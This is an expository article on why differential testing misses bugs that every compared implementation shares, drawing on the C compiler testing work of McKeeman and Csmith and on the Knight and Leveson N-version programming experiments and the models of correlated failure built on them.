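# Bugs that differential testing misses because every implementation shares them

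## What does differential testing compare, and what can it not see?

In differential testing, a tester runs one input through several programs that should behave alike, compares the outputs, and treats any difference as evidence of a bug. Testers use it on compilers (which translate source code into a form a machine can run), database engines, cryptographic libraries, and other software that exists in more than one version. It has found hundreds of bugs in C compilers alone. It cannot detect a bug that makes every program give the same wrong output, because the outputs don't differ.

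An *implementation* is one of several programs meant to satisfy the same specification. A *discrepancy* is an input on which the compared implementations give different outputs. A *fault* is a mistake in the code, and a *failure* is a wrong output on a particular input. One fault may cause failures on many inputs or on almost none.

### The missing oracle

A test is useful only if the tester has an *oracle*, which is some way to tell whether the output is right. Oracles are easy to find for small functions. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a review of the field, gives the example of a function that decides whether a year is a leap year, where everybody knows the answers in advance. But nobody knows in advance what a compiler should output for a random 500-line program.

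The difficulty of deciding whether a program's output is correct is called the oracle problem, and it limits how far testing can be automated. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues observe that nearly four decades of research on generating test inputs did not help determine whether the resulting outputs were correct. A machine can generate millions of inputs, but that speed is wasted if a person has to work out each expected output by hand.

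A tester can detect some wrong outputs without an elaborate oracle. A crash is never correct, and a simple check can catch outputs that break a condition every correct output meets. For example, any year that a function identifies as a leap year must be divisible by 4. But checks like these miss a compiled program that runs without crashing and prints a plausible wrong number. Differential testing looks for that kind of failure by comparing outputs across implementations.

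The standard account of differential testing is McKeeman's *Differential Testing for Software* (1998), which describes several years of testing C compilers at Digital Equipment Corporation. Engineers building reactor protection systems were already comparing pairs of separately written programs by about 1980. Susan Brilliant and John Knight called this practice comparison testing and analysed it in an appendix to Knight's *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis* (1987).

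### The procedure

McKeeman describes the method as using computer time in place of human effort. The tester first generates inputs, and their quality matters because random characters rarely get past the first stage of a C compiler. McKeeman therefore built test programs at seven levels of quality, from strings of characters up to programs that compile, run, obey the C standard and print enough output for a difference to show.

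Each test then goes to the compiler under test and to one or more comparison compilers, and an analyzer program sorts the results. If the compiler under test crashes or hangs, the analyzer files the test for inspection. If a comparison compiler crashes or hangs, the analyzer discards the test, since the aim was not to find other companies' bugs. If every compiler succeeds but the compiled test program terminates abnormally in only some runs, the analyzer files that test too. If all the runs finish but their outputs differ, it files the test as a difference. It discards the rest, including every test on which all the compilers agree.

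Before a person looks at a filed test, a second program shortens it by deleting statements, simplifying constants and so on, keeping each change only if the problem persists. This typically cuts 500 or 600 lines to a few, and often takes 10,000 or more compilations.

That person still has to decide which implementation is at fault. If two implementations disagree and the specification permits only one answer, at least one is wrong, but the discrepancy doesn't show which. With three or more, the tester can take a vote. *JEST* (2021), a paper on testing JavaScript engines, states the usual rule that an implementation whose result differs from the majority's may have a bug. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, call voting a heuristic. The tester can also treat one implementation as correct, as a *reference model*, and compare the others against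 it. A company replacing an old compiler might do this because its customers depend on the old behaviour, right or wrong.

### One function, three compilers

Yang and colleagues open their paper with a three-line C function that sets `x`, a `signed char`, to 1 and `y`, an `unsigned char`, to 255, then returns the value of `x > y`. Both types are one-byte integers. A `signed char` normally runs from −128 to 127 and an `unsigned char` from 0 to 255. In C, a comparison gives 1 if true and 0 if false.

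The correct result is 0. Under a rule of the standard reproduced in Shape of Code's *6.3.1.1 Boolean, characters, and integers*, C converts both bytes to `int` before comparing them, because `int` can hold all their values. The code should therefore test whether 1 is greater than 255. The version of GCC that came with Ubuntu Linux 8.04.1 produced code that returned 1. A compiler would make this mistake if it skipped the conversion and read both bytes as signed, because the bits that represent 255 in an unsigned byte represent −1 in a signed one, and 1 is greater than −1.

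The vote worked well in this case. Regehr reported in *gcc-4.2.3 on Hardy/ia32 miscompiles simple code* that all the other compilers returned 0, including two older versions of GCC on the same system. GCC 4.2.3 without Ubuntu's patches also returned 0, which suggested that the patches caused the error. In *Bugs introduced in GCC?*, Watson (2008), an Ubuntu developer, confirmed the error, and a corrected package went out that October.

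Official versions of GCC had a related bug that same August. They mishandled a comparison between a `char` and an `unsigned short`, and the GCC developer rguenth (2008), in *possible integer codegen bug*, pointed to the same rule about `int`. So suppose that three compilers, A, B and C, all compile the function above, and that any number of them may get it wrong.

| Compilers in error | A returns | B returns | C returns | What the tester sees | Conclusion from the vote |
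|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | Agreement | No bug (true) |
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | Discrepancy | A is faulty (true) |
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 0 | Discrepancy | C is faulty (false) |
| A, B and C | 1 | 1 | 1 | Agreement | No bug (false) |

If compilers A and B produce the same wrong output, the tester blames the third compiler, which is correct. If all three produce the same wrong output, the analyzer discards the test because the outputs match, just as they would if all three were right.

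The function can return only 0 or 1, so compilers that get it wrong must return the same wrong value. Most test programs print a wider range of outputs, such as a checksum over all their variables, so two faulty compilers may well print different wrong numbers. A *coincident failure* occurs when two or more implementations fail on the same input, whether or not their wrong outputs match. A *shared bug* is a mistake that makes all, or a majority, of the compared implementations give the same wrong output. Popov and Littlewood (2004) point out in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* that if at least one version is right, comparison is certain to reveal the others' failures, but if every version fails, it may reveal nothing. For AI models, the corresponding measure is *error agreement*, how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong.

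Whether a bug counts as shared also depends on what the tester chose to compare. Even-Mendoza, Cadar and Donaldson note in *CSMITHEDGE* that many testers compare a single compiler with itself at different optimisation levels. Ubuntu's GCC returned 1 at every level, so a tester who ran only that compiler would have found no difference to investigate.

### Harmless differences and wrong majorities

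Many discrepancies are not bugs. Even-Mendoza and colleagues give the example of a C function that prints a message if `x*x` is less than zero. When `x` is 1,000,000, the square is too large for a 32-bit integer. Without optimisation, the result wraps round to a negative number and the program prints the message, but at a higher optimisation level it prints nothing, because the compiler has removed the test on the basis that a square cannot be negative. Both results are legitimate because the C standard leaves signed overflow *undefined*, which means that a program containing it may do anything.

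Testers therefore work hard to avoid such inputs or remove them afterwards. McKeeman regenerated each suspicious program with a check around every arithmetic operation and dropped the test if a check failed. Yang and colleagues designed their generator, Csmith, to produce programs that avoid undefined behaviour. The problem persists in other fields. *SmartOracle* (2026) reports that most of what a typical randomised differential testing campaign flags is not an actionable bug. *Chai* (2026), which tests cryptographic libraries, reruns, simplifies and classifies each disagreement before treating it as a finding. Some disagreements turn out to be vulnerabilities, some are ambiguities in the specification, and some have no consequence.

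A wrong majority is harder to handle because there is a real bug, but the vote identifies the wrong implementation as faulty. The bug can still be found, since the disagreement prompts a person to examine the test. Yang and colleagues say they would catch a wrong majority when they checked the failing program by hand. McKeeman proposed ranking competing compilers by how many votes each one loses per million tests, leaving the developers of a losing compiler to either fix the bug or prove the majority wrong.

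*N-version programming* has no such appeal to a human. Several teams implement one specification separately, and a voter picks the majority output while the system is running. An aircraft in flight cannot wait for someone to check the specification, so if the majority is wrong, the system acts on the wrong output.

When every implementation gives the same wrong answer, the tester has no reason to investigate. Barr and colleagues judge test oracles against a *ground truth*, an ideal oracle that always gives the right verdict. They call an oracle *sound* if everything it accepts is correct and *complete* if it accepts everything that is correct. If agreement among implementations counts as acceptance, a harmless difference is a failure of completeness, because the tester rejects a set of outputs that are all permitted. A unanimous wrong answer is a failure of soundness. Better test generation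 can prevent many harmless differences, but it doesn't help detect unanimous errors because the outputs don't contain the information needed to do so.

It can even be unclear whether a unanimous answer is wrong. Regehr, one of Csmith's authors, mentions the C expression `INT_MIN % -1`, the remainder when the most negative integer is divided by −1. By his reading, the 1999 standard defined the result, but most compilers treated it as undefined, and the committee writing the next standard was changing the text to match them. He thought that when all the compilers agree, their behaviour is probably correct and the standard needs updating. That is reasonable for C, because so much existing code depends on what compilers do, but it would be a poor approach for software that checks security certificates.

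### What a partial overlap costs

Two faults in different programs rarely have identical effects. They may cause the same wrong output on some inputs and make the programs disagree on others. Brilliant and Knight analyzed how this affects testing that compares two programs.

Let *p* be the probability that a random test triggers a given fault, A. With a perfect oracle, the tester needs 1/*p* tests on average to detect A. Let *r* be the overlap ratio, the share of A's failures on which the other program fails identically. Comparison misses those failures, so each test detects A with probability (1 − *r*)*p*, and the tester needs 1/((1 − *r*)*p*) tests on average. That is 1/(1 − *r*) times as many as with a perfect oracle, or twice as many if half the failures overlap and ten times as many if nine-tenths do.

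This is the worst case. The other program's fault, B, usually causes failures of its own too, and once the tester finds and fixes B, it no longer hides A. Suppose that B fails alone as often as A does. The first visible failure then takes 1/(2(1 − *r*)*p*) tests on average, and half the time it exposes A. Otherwise it exposes B, and finding A takes a further 1/*p* tests on average. The overall slowdown is therefore (2 − *r*)/(2 − 2*r*), which is 1.5 at *r* = 0.5 and 5.5 at *r* = 0.9.

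For a fault that one test in a million triggers, a tester with a perfect oracle needs about 3 million tests for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. In the worst case, comparison needs about 6 million at *r* = 0.5 and about 150 million at *r* = 0.98. These numbers are large but practical when the tests run unattended. At *r* = 1 both formulas become infinite. So partly shared faults mostly require more machine time, and the serious problem is limited to faults whose failures coincide completely or very nearly so.

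### The selection effect

Differential testing reports a bug only when the implementations' outputs differ, so the number of reported bugs doesn't show how many others make every implementation give the same wrong output. Suppose three compilers have 100 faults between them, each confined to one compiler. Another three have the same 100 faults plus 50 that all three share and that always produce the same wrong output. The tester gets the same reports from both groups.

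*Testing Database Engines via Pivoted Query Synthesis* (2020) notes that differential testing misses any bug that all the compared database systems share. *SPECA* (2026), a study of the programs that run the Ethereum blockchain, makes the same point about bugs that arise when every team misreads the specification. When a reader of Regehr's blog suggested that his group's testing might inherently miss bugs common to all compilers, Regehr agreed that it could. He wrote that all they could do was add more C implementations and assume that somebody had got it right.

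Testers can count cases where some, but not all, implementations agree on a wrong answer, as in the two-out-of-three row of the table. Yang and colleagues looked for such cases and found none among unrelated compilers. That result is better evidence about shared bugs than their total of over 325 reported bugs, but applying it to bugs that every implementation shares requires extrapolation.

The effect also grows as testing goes on, because developers fix the faults that cause discrepancies while those that cause only identical failures remain. Brilliant and Knight used this against an earlier analysis by Saglietti and Ehrenberger, which had assumed that two versions are less likely to fail identically than to disagree. They accepted the assumption for the start of testing, but argued that after exhaustive comparison the probability of disagreement is zero, while the probability of identical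 failure may not be. Popov and Littlewood reach the same end point under their most pessimistic assumption, that coincident failures are always identical. The individual programs improve, but their differences disappear, and eventually they all fail on the same inputs. A million tests without a discrepancy may therefore mean that few faults are left, or that every program shares the remaining ones.

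To estimate how often programs fail together, researchers need an oracle from outside the comparison or a model of how failures are distributed across inputs. The usual model starts from the *difficulty function*, θ(*x*), which is the probability that a randomly drawn program fails on input *x*. The program is drawn from all those that might have been written to a given specification, some more likely than others. If three programs are drawn independently, the chance that all three fail on *x* is θ(*x*) cubed, which is one in a million when θ(*x*) is 0.01 and one in eight when it is 0.5. The three may still fail in different ways, in which case comparing their outputs reveals the failure.

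## How often do separately written programs fail on the same input?

Programs written by separate teams fail together far more often than they would by chance, although they rarely all fail at once. The engineers who developed N-version programming assumed that such programs would fail *independently*, meaning that one program's failure on an input would not make another's more likely. If each program fails on one input in a thousand, independence implies that two programs would both fail on one in a million, and three would all fail on one in a billion.

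Testers also had reason to care whether separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) describes a common argument for writing safety-critical software twice, which is that testers could run both versions on huge numbers of cases and accept every output on which they agreed. The researchers in two early experiments tested this way, so they could have missed any error the versions shared.

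### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson tested statistically whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a Pascal program from the same specification. They were told not to discuss the work with each other.

The specification, originally from an aerospace company, describes part of an anti-missile system. The program receives up to 100 points representing radar echoes and checks fifteen conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius. It then combines the results to decide whether to launch an interceptor. It must also output its intermediate results, so each run yields 241 true-or-false values, including the launch decision.

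Knight and Leveson tried to rule out trivial reasons for programs to fail together. They rewrote the specification to remove ambiguities found in an earlier experiment on the same problem. They gave every student a function for comparing real numbers to limited precision, so that rounding differences would not count as failures. Each finished program had to pass an acceptance test of 200 random inputs. Every program got a different set, because a common set would have filtered the same faults out of all of them.

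All the programs then ran on the same million random inputs. The oracle was a twenty-eighth program, which had already been through several million tests. A program failed a test if it crashed or any of its 241 values differed from the oracle's.

The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, 23 (including those six) passed more than 99.9 per cent of the tests, and the worst failed just under 1 per cent. But on 1,255 tests, at least two programs failed.

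To find out how many such tests independence would produce, let *p*ᵢ be the share of tests on which program *i* failed. The probability that no program fails on a given test is then

P₀ = (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*₂₇).

The probability P₁ that exactly one program fails is the sum, over all 27 programs, of the probability that the given program fails and the other 26 succeed. The probability that two or more fail is then 1 − P₀ − P₁. At the failure rates from the experiment, the expected number of such tests if failures were independent is about 127 in a million, with a standard deviation of 11. The actual count was ten times as high. Knight and Leveson calculated a *z*-statistic, the distance from the expected count in standard deviations, of 100.51. A value above 2.33 was enough to reject independence with 99 per cent confidence.

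The excess is most extreme where several programs failed at once:

| Programs failing on the same test | Tests observed | Tests expected under independence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 551 | 126 |
| 3 | 343 | 0.5 |
| 4 to 8 | 361 | 0.001 |

Shared teaching at one university does not explain this. One Virginia program failed on 323 tests, and a program written 3,000 miles away in Irvine failed on all of them. The Irvine program failed on only 936 tests in total, so if the two programs failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would be about 0.3.

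### The mistakes behind the failures

Knight and Leveson located 45 faults. By their preliminary analysis, about half involved two or more programs.

In one of these mistakes, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons would be equivalent in exact arithmetic, but a cosine changes very slowly near 0 and 180 degrees, so two different angles can have cosines that look equal at limited precision. The mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but it made more than one program fail on the same test only eight times.

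Another concerned whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can check this by measuring the angle at one of the points, which must be either 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. As a result, one program failed on 231 tests and another on 37, all of which were among the 231. The overlap ratio *r* from the previous section is at most 1 for the smaller set of failures and 0.16 for the larger. Both programmers had made the same mistake, but when it caused a failure depended on the rest of each program's algorithm.

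Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) analysed the faults in detail and found that apparently different logical errors still caused correlated failures. Some inputs were special cases that created difficulty in several parts of the solution. For instance, an input with three points almost in line might cause an error in one program's angle calculation and in another's circle calculation. They concluded that minor differences in how the teams worked would do little to prevent correlated failures.

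Reading the code gives only limited evidence of how often two programs fail on the same input, because programs with unrelated mistakes may regularly fail together and programs with the same mistake may hardly ever do so.

### The dispute

The experiment drew years of criticism from Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. Knight and Leveson quote the objections and answer them one by one in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990).

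The critics complained mainly about quality, describing a casual process with classroom programmers and only 200 acceptance tests. Avizienis conjectured that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied that the students had tested their own programs before the acceptance tests, which served only to screen out unsuitable programs. The programs in their experiment failed on an average of 0.07 per cent of inputs, compared with 27 per cent in an earlier experiment by Kelly, although Knight and Leveson conceded that Kelly's inputs may have been deliberately difficult. They also pointed to an Irvine participant with more than ten years of professional experience, whose program's failures correlated with those of a program by a Virginia student with no professional experience.

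The critics also cited a rival result from UCLA, where six teams had written flight control software and only one identical pair was found among the 82 faults removed before acceptance. Knight and Leveson replied that this count is not evidence about independence, which concerns failures rather than faults. Avizienis and Lyu had published no failure rates for the experiment.

They had a further answer that matters more for differential testing. The UCLA specification dictated the algorithms in detail, and the testing involved checking the programs against each other, which would naturally turn up few identical faults. Identical faults made up 2 of the 82 found before acceptance, and 2 of the 11 that later testing and code inspection uncovered. Four faults are too few to prove anything, but the share of identical faults rose after acceptance, as it would if the earlier testing had tended to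 miss them.

The objection that the programs were small is harder to dismiss. The missile specification was six pages long, and one student implemented it in 327 lines. Knight and Leveson pointed out that the UCLA programs were also tiny by industrial standards, but that doesn't show how large software behaves. In 1986 they had limited their conclusion to the one problem they studied.

The critics' case on independence is now weak. Four universities produced 20 programs for a NASA experiment, and those programs did not fail independently either. Kelly co-wrote the paper that reports this result, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991). *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) reports the same result from a repeat of the missile experiment with AI systems as the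 programmers.

### Why separate work does not make failures independent

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, proved that programs written completely independently can still fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. The students may have influenced one another or read the same textbooks, but neither is necessary for their programs to fail together in this way.

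Their proof uses the difficulty function θ(*x*), which they call the intensity of coincident errors. Take one input *x* and draw two programs independently. Each fails with probability θ(*x*), so both fail with probability θ(*x*)². For a random input, average this over all inputs, weighting each by how often it occurs. The result is E[θ²], where E denotes that average. The variance of θ, which measures how much difficulty varies between inputs, is by definition E[θ²] − E[θ]². Therefore

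P(both fail) = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

E[θ] is the failure rate of an average program, so two programs would both fail on the same input at a rate of E[θ]² if their failures were independent. The variance is added to that rate. It cannot be negative, and it is zero only if every input that can occur is equally difficult, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications.

Separately written programs can fail together far more often than they would if their failures were independent. Suppose that half of all programs fail on each of the most difficult 1 per cent of inputs, and none fail on the rest. One program then fails on 0.5 per cent of inputs, and two fail together on 1% × ½ × ½, or 0.25 per cent. If failures were independent, two would fail together on 0.5 per cent squared, or 0.0025 per cent, so the true rate is 100 times as high. This is because the first program fails only on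 difficult inputs, where the second has a 50 per cent chance of failing, compared with 0.5 per cent across all inputs.

Two programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent because some inputs cause more programs to fail than others. This can happen even when the average failure rate is low. If every input caused 0.5 per cent of programs to fail, the average program would be as reliable as in the example, but two programs would fail together only at the rate expected from independent failures.

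Adding programs to the example helps a tester who investigates every disagreement, because each addition halves the probability that every program fails on the same input, from 0.25 per cent for two programs to 0.125 per cent for three and about 0.001 per cent for ten. It does not make a majority vote more reliable. Each program is as likely to be wrong as right on a difficult input, so a majority of three programs, or of 101, is wrong on half the difficult inputs. The vote therefore fails on 0.5 per cent of all inputs, the same as a single program. If 60 per cent of programs failed on each difficult input, adding programs would make the vote less reliable.

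The students' programs fall between independence and this example. On average, each of the 27 programs failed on about 702 tests in a million, and each pair failed together on about 13. So when one program failed a test, another had about a 1.8 per cent chance of failing it too, compared with 0.07 per cent on a random test.

The formula describes averages over many possible programs, so two particular programs may never fail on the same input. Eckhardt and Lee compare this to getting two heads from a coin, which doesn't show that the coin is biased. The difficulty function is also very hard to measure, since estimating θ(*x*) for one input requires many separately written programs. In practice, the theory gives testers a reason not to assume that failures are independent, but it doesn't provide a number to use instead.

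### Using different methods

In Eckhardt and Lee's model, all the teams draw from one population of possible programs. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let the teams work by different methods, for example in different programming languages or with different test procedures. Each method then has a difficulty function of its own. For one program written by method A and another by method B, the same steps as before give

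P(both fail) = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is positive if inputs that are difficult under one method tend to be difficult under the other, and negative if they tend to be easy. When it is negative, the two programs fail together less often than independent programs would.

To continue the example, suppose each method has its own difficult 1 per cent of inputs, which defeat half of its programs. If the two sets don't overlap, two programs that use different methods never fail together. If half of each set overlaps, they fail together on 0.125 per cent of inputs. That is half the rate for two programs that use the same method, but still 50 times the rate if failures were independent. To reach the independent rate, the methods could share only one in a hundred of their difficult inputs.

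Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) report in *Modelling software design diversity* that Littlewood and Miller calculated correlations from two sets of data. The correlation was positive for the missile programs and negative for the other set, which came from an experiment with deliberately planted errors. Littlewood and colleagues call the negative case rather contrived, and see no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real project.

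Mixing methods should still help on average. The chance that an A program and a B program fail together is at most the average of the chances for two A programs and for two B programs. But it can exceed the chance for two A programs if method B produces much worse software. This matters less to a tester choosing implementations to compare than to an engineer building a redundant system, because a poor implementation takes up the tester's time with its bugs but doesn't put anyone in danger.

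### Failing together without agreeing

So far, two programs have counted as failing together whether or not their wrong outputs matched. Knight and Leveson treated a voting system as having failed whenever a majority of its programs did. Joseph objected that such a system delivers a wrong result only if the wrong outputs are similar. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that delivers no result has also failed. Their reply is fair for an anti-missile system, but Joseph's distinction is essential for differential testing, which misses a shared failure only when the wrong outputs match.

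How often wrong outputs match depends partly on how many are possible. With a yes-or-no output, as in the `x > y` example, any two failures must match. If there are *m* possible wrong outputs and each failing program produces one at random, two failing programs agree with probability 1/*m*. For a 32-bit checksum, that is about one in 4.3 billion.

Wrong outputs aren't random when programmers make the same mistake. Let *q*ᵥ be the probability that a failing program gives the wrong output *v*. Two failing programs then agree with probability equal to the sum of *q*ᵥ² over all wrong outputs. If 60 per cent of failing programs contain the same error and give the same output, while the others' outputs vary widely, the sum is about 0.36, however many outputs are possible.

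Here is what that does to the pair of programs in the original example, which fail together on 0.25 per cent of inputs:

| Kind of output | Chance that two failures match | Inputs on which both programs give the same wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 | 0.25% |
| 1,000 equally likely wrong outputs | 0.001 | 0.00025% |
| Many possible outputs, but 60% of failing programs give the same one | 0.36 | 0.09% |

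When programs have many possible outputs, differential testing is very good at catching unrelated faults that happen to affect the same input, but much worse at catching faults that come from a shared misunderstanding.

Testers can sometimes compare intermediate results as well as final outputs. Two of the missile programs might both wrongly decide to launch while disagreeing about which of the fifteen conditions hold, and comparing all 241 values would reveal the disagreement. But every team must then calculate the same intermediate results, which makes the programs more alike. The UCLA researchers acknowledged that their checkpoints had restricted the programmers' choices in this way.

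### What a comparison would have caught

Testing separately written versions against each other is also called *back-to-back testing*. Brilliant, Knight and Ammann study its performance in *On the performance of software testing using multiple versions* (1990). It works well only if the versions' failures are not too strongly correlated. We can use the counts from the missile experiment to calculate how much correlation would have reduced its effectiveness there. The table below gives averages over every possible pair and every possible group of three. We pessimistically assume that programs which fail together always give the same wrong output, so comparing outputs reveals nothing when every program in the pair or group fails.

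| Programs compared | Tests in a million on which at least one fails | Tests on which all fail | Tests on which all would fail under independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,392 | 13 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 2,069 | 1.1 | 0.0002 |
| All 27 | 16,461 | 0 | 0 |

Three programs failed together about 7,000 times as often as they would have if their failures were independent. A safety certification that assumed independence would have badly underestimated the risk of joint failure, but the effect on differential testing was small. Comparing two programs would have missed at most 0.9 per cent of the tests that caused a failure, and comparing three would have missed about 0.05 per cent. No test caused more than eight of the 27 programs to fail, so a majority vote among all of them would have been right every time.

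Voting among three programs also did reasonably well. In an average group of three, at least two programs failed on about 37 tests in a million, compared with 702 for an average single program. That is a 19-fold improvement, but it would have been more than 600-fold if the programs had failed independently. These figures are averages, and Littlewood and colleagues point out that some groups did worse than some single programs.

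The table is less reassuring than it may look, because it counts failing tests and a tester wants to find faults. The Irvine program failed all 323 tests that the Virginia program failed. If their wrong outputs matched, comparing the two would have revealed none of the Virginia program's failures. The Irvine program's other 613 failures would have prompted an investigation, but it contained two faults. If one of them caused the shared failures and no others, fixing only the other would have left the two programs agreeing on every test while still failing those 323.

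The experiment would also have missed any mistake common to all 28 programs written for the problem, because the oracle was one of them. Knight and Leveson considered such a mistake possible but very unlikely, and noted that it would only strengthen their case against independence. For a tester, however, this is the kind of fault that matters most.

Evidence from professional software is less complete. Littlewood and colleagues report an experiment with industrial programmers in which a second version masked about 70 per cent of the failures that the first would have had alone. Knight and Leveson cite a finding that about half of the redundant software systems then in practical use in Europe had shared faults. Neither figure measures how often the versions gave matching wrong outputs. Yang and colleagues found no matching wrong outputs among unrelated C compilers, which are far larger than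 the student programs.

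## Why did Csmith find no shared wrong answers among C compilers?

Csmith, the program generator that Yang and colleagues built at the University of Utah, exposed hundreds of compiler bugs, but the team never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong answer. The most likely reason is that Csmith mostly tests optimisation, where compilers differ most internally. It also avoids the parts of C that are hardest to interpret. GCC and LLVM, the compiler framework behind Clang, do give the same wrong answer in one of those parts.

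### Programs with one meaning

Csmith's programs must be varied enough to expose bugs, but each must have only one correct output. They must therefore avoid all 191 kinds of undefined behaviour in C99, the 1999 version of the C standard. They also must not depend on any of its 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, where the compiler may choose among several options, such as the order in which it evaluates a function's arguments.

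Csmith builds a program from the top down, starting with a single function. At each point it picks a construct at random from a grammar for part of C and checks the new code before keeping it. To check it, Csmith tracks which variables each pointer may point to and which variables each expression may read or change. For example, if `func` might change `p`, the result of `p + func()` could depend on which side the compiler evaluates first, so Csmith drops the call and tries something else.

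Loops are harder because they can make earlier code unsafe. A line that writes through the pointer `p` may be safe on the first pass but not on the second, if a later line in the loop sets `p` to null. Csmith therefore checks each loop again when it is complete, and deletes code from the end until the program is safe. It puts arithmetic that might overflow inside small wrapper functions that check the numbers while the program runs.

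The finished program prints a checksum of its non-pointer global variables. A tester compares this checksum across several compilers, usually at several optimisation levels.

### Hundreds of bugs, none of them shared

Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 bugs to 11 compiler teams. Five of the compilers were commercial products, five were open source, and the last was CompCert, which comes with a machine-checked proof that much of it is correct. The commercial vendors didn't welcome the reports, so the researchers generally stopped testing those products after finding a few bugs in each. GCC and LLVM account for 281 of the total:

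| | GCC | LLVM |
|---|---|---|
| All reported bugs | 79 | 202 |
| Compiler crashes | 50 | 136 |
| Wrong code | 29 | 66 |
| Wrong code even with optimisation off | 2 | 9 |

By the time of Yang (2014), in *Random Testing of Open Source C Compilers*, the count for these two compilers had passed 450.

A compiler that crashes produces no output to compare, so only the 95 wrong-code bugs in the table could have led to a shared wrong answer. Yang and colleagues had never seen two unrelated compilers, let alone a majority, give the same incorrect output for a Csmith program, and every vote they had seen had a clear winner. They therefore thought it unlikely that every compiler would ever give the same wrong output, though they acknowledged that they wouldn't detect it if it happened.

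A reader commenting on *Who Fuzzes the Fuzzer?*, a blog post about debugging Csmith itself, asked whether the same bugs ever turned up in several compilers. The reply was "almost never", with a link to an example. This is slightly less absolute than the paper but doesn't necessarily contradict it, because two compilers can have the same bug without printing the same wrong checksum.

The Csmith paper describes the result as no evidence of correlated failures and contrasts it with Knight and Leveson's experiment. But that experiment counted joint failures whether or not the outputs matched. Compilers could fail on the same program quite often without ever printing the same wrong checksum.

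Some of the compilers probably did miscompile the same programs. In one experiment, the Utah team compiled a million Csmith programs with ten versions of LLVM and eleven of GCC. LLVM 2.4 produced wrong code for about 7.5 per cent of them and GCC 4.1.0 for about 0.04 per cent. Even if those failures were independent, both compilers would have failed on about 32 of the same programs. Newer versions failed too rarely for joint failures to show up. LLVM 2.8 failed on about 2 of the million programs and GCC 4.5.0 on about 54, so they would probably have had no joint failures even if these were a thousand times as common as independence implies.

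The result is better evidence about whether compilers contain the same bugs. If two compilers make the same mistake on the same expression, they should calculate the same wrong value and usually the same wrong checksum. If the 95 wrong-code bugs were a random sample, finding no matching outputs among them would suggest, with 95 per cent confidence, that fewer than about 3 per cent of wrong-code bugs produce matching outputs. But the sample includes only bugs that Csmith can find.

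### Different compilers, different internals

A compiler usually works in three stages. The front end translates the source code into an *intermediate representation*, a language that only the compiler uses. The middle end optimises the program in that form, and the back end turns it into machine code. Yang and colleagues suggest that different compilers' failures don't match because most compiler bugs are in passes that work on intermediate representations, which vary widely between compilers. GCC uses GIMPLE and RTL, while LLVM mainly uses LLVM IR.

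Regehr, one of the team, added that an optimiser's main problem, changing a program without changing what it does, has little to do with the C standard. Each compiler does this with different code. He guessed that Knight and Leveson's students had made matching mistakes because more of their work involved interpreting the specification. He hadn't found any compilers that shared a bug because their developers had followed the same flawed textbook or paper, though he had half expected to.

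The bugs fit this explanation fairly well. The most common cause was a faulty safety check, which determines whether an optimisation is valid for a particular piece of code. For instance, LLVM simplified `(x==0)||(x<-3)` to `x<-3`, which gives the wrong answer when `x` is 0, because its safety check compared 0 and −3 as unsigned numbers.

Other compilers also confused signed and unsigned numbers. When GCC copied the body of a function into the code that called it, it sometimes turned an unsigned byte between 128 and 255 into a negative number. CompCert compiled `-1 <= (1 && x)` to 0 instead of 1 because it treated a signed comparison as unsigned. These mistakes are similar but affect different programs, just as the cosine mistakes in the missile experiment mostly affected different tests.

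However, Csmith found most of its bugs in the later stages partly because of how the team designed it. They wanted to test the middle end, so they tuned 80 probabilities by hand to produce code that would exercise it. They also left out variations in source code that a front end would quickly remove, such as extra brackets. Of the 281 bugs in GCC and LLVM, they traced only 10 to a front end. That low count doesn't show that front ends have few bugs, or that different front ends have different ones.

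### Which shared bugs could Csmith have found?

Comparing optimisation levels lets a tester find some bugs that every compiler shares. If every compiler makes the same mistake at a high optimisation level but gives the right answer with optimisation off, the checksums will still differ. Only 11 of the 95 wrong-code bugs in GCC and LLVM appeared with optimisation off, so the Utah team could have detected any of the other 84 even if every compiler had shared it.

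Regehr's *C Puzzle* gives an example in which two compilers agree with each other at each optimization level, but their output changes between levels. The program uses a *union* to store a 16-bit integer and a 32-bit integer in the same memory. It writes 0 to the smaller integer through a pointer, writes 1 to the larger through another pointer, and prints the smaller. GCC and Clang both printed 1 at `-O1` and 0 at `-O2`. A tester who compared them only at `-O2` would have seen no problem.

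It isn't clear that either compiler was wrong. Regehr ran two analysis tools on the program, and neither found undefined behaviour. But one reader pointed to GCC's manual, which says that accessing a union this way is undefined, and others blamed inconsistencies in the C standard. When Regehr changed the program slightly, GCC printed 1 at every level while Clang still switched to 0.

Comparing optimization levels is much less useful when a compiler's developers misread the standard. If the front end translates an expression incorrectly, it passes the error to every later stage, so the output may be wrong at every level, as it was when Ubuntu's GCC compiled `x > y`.

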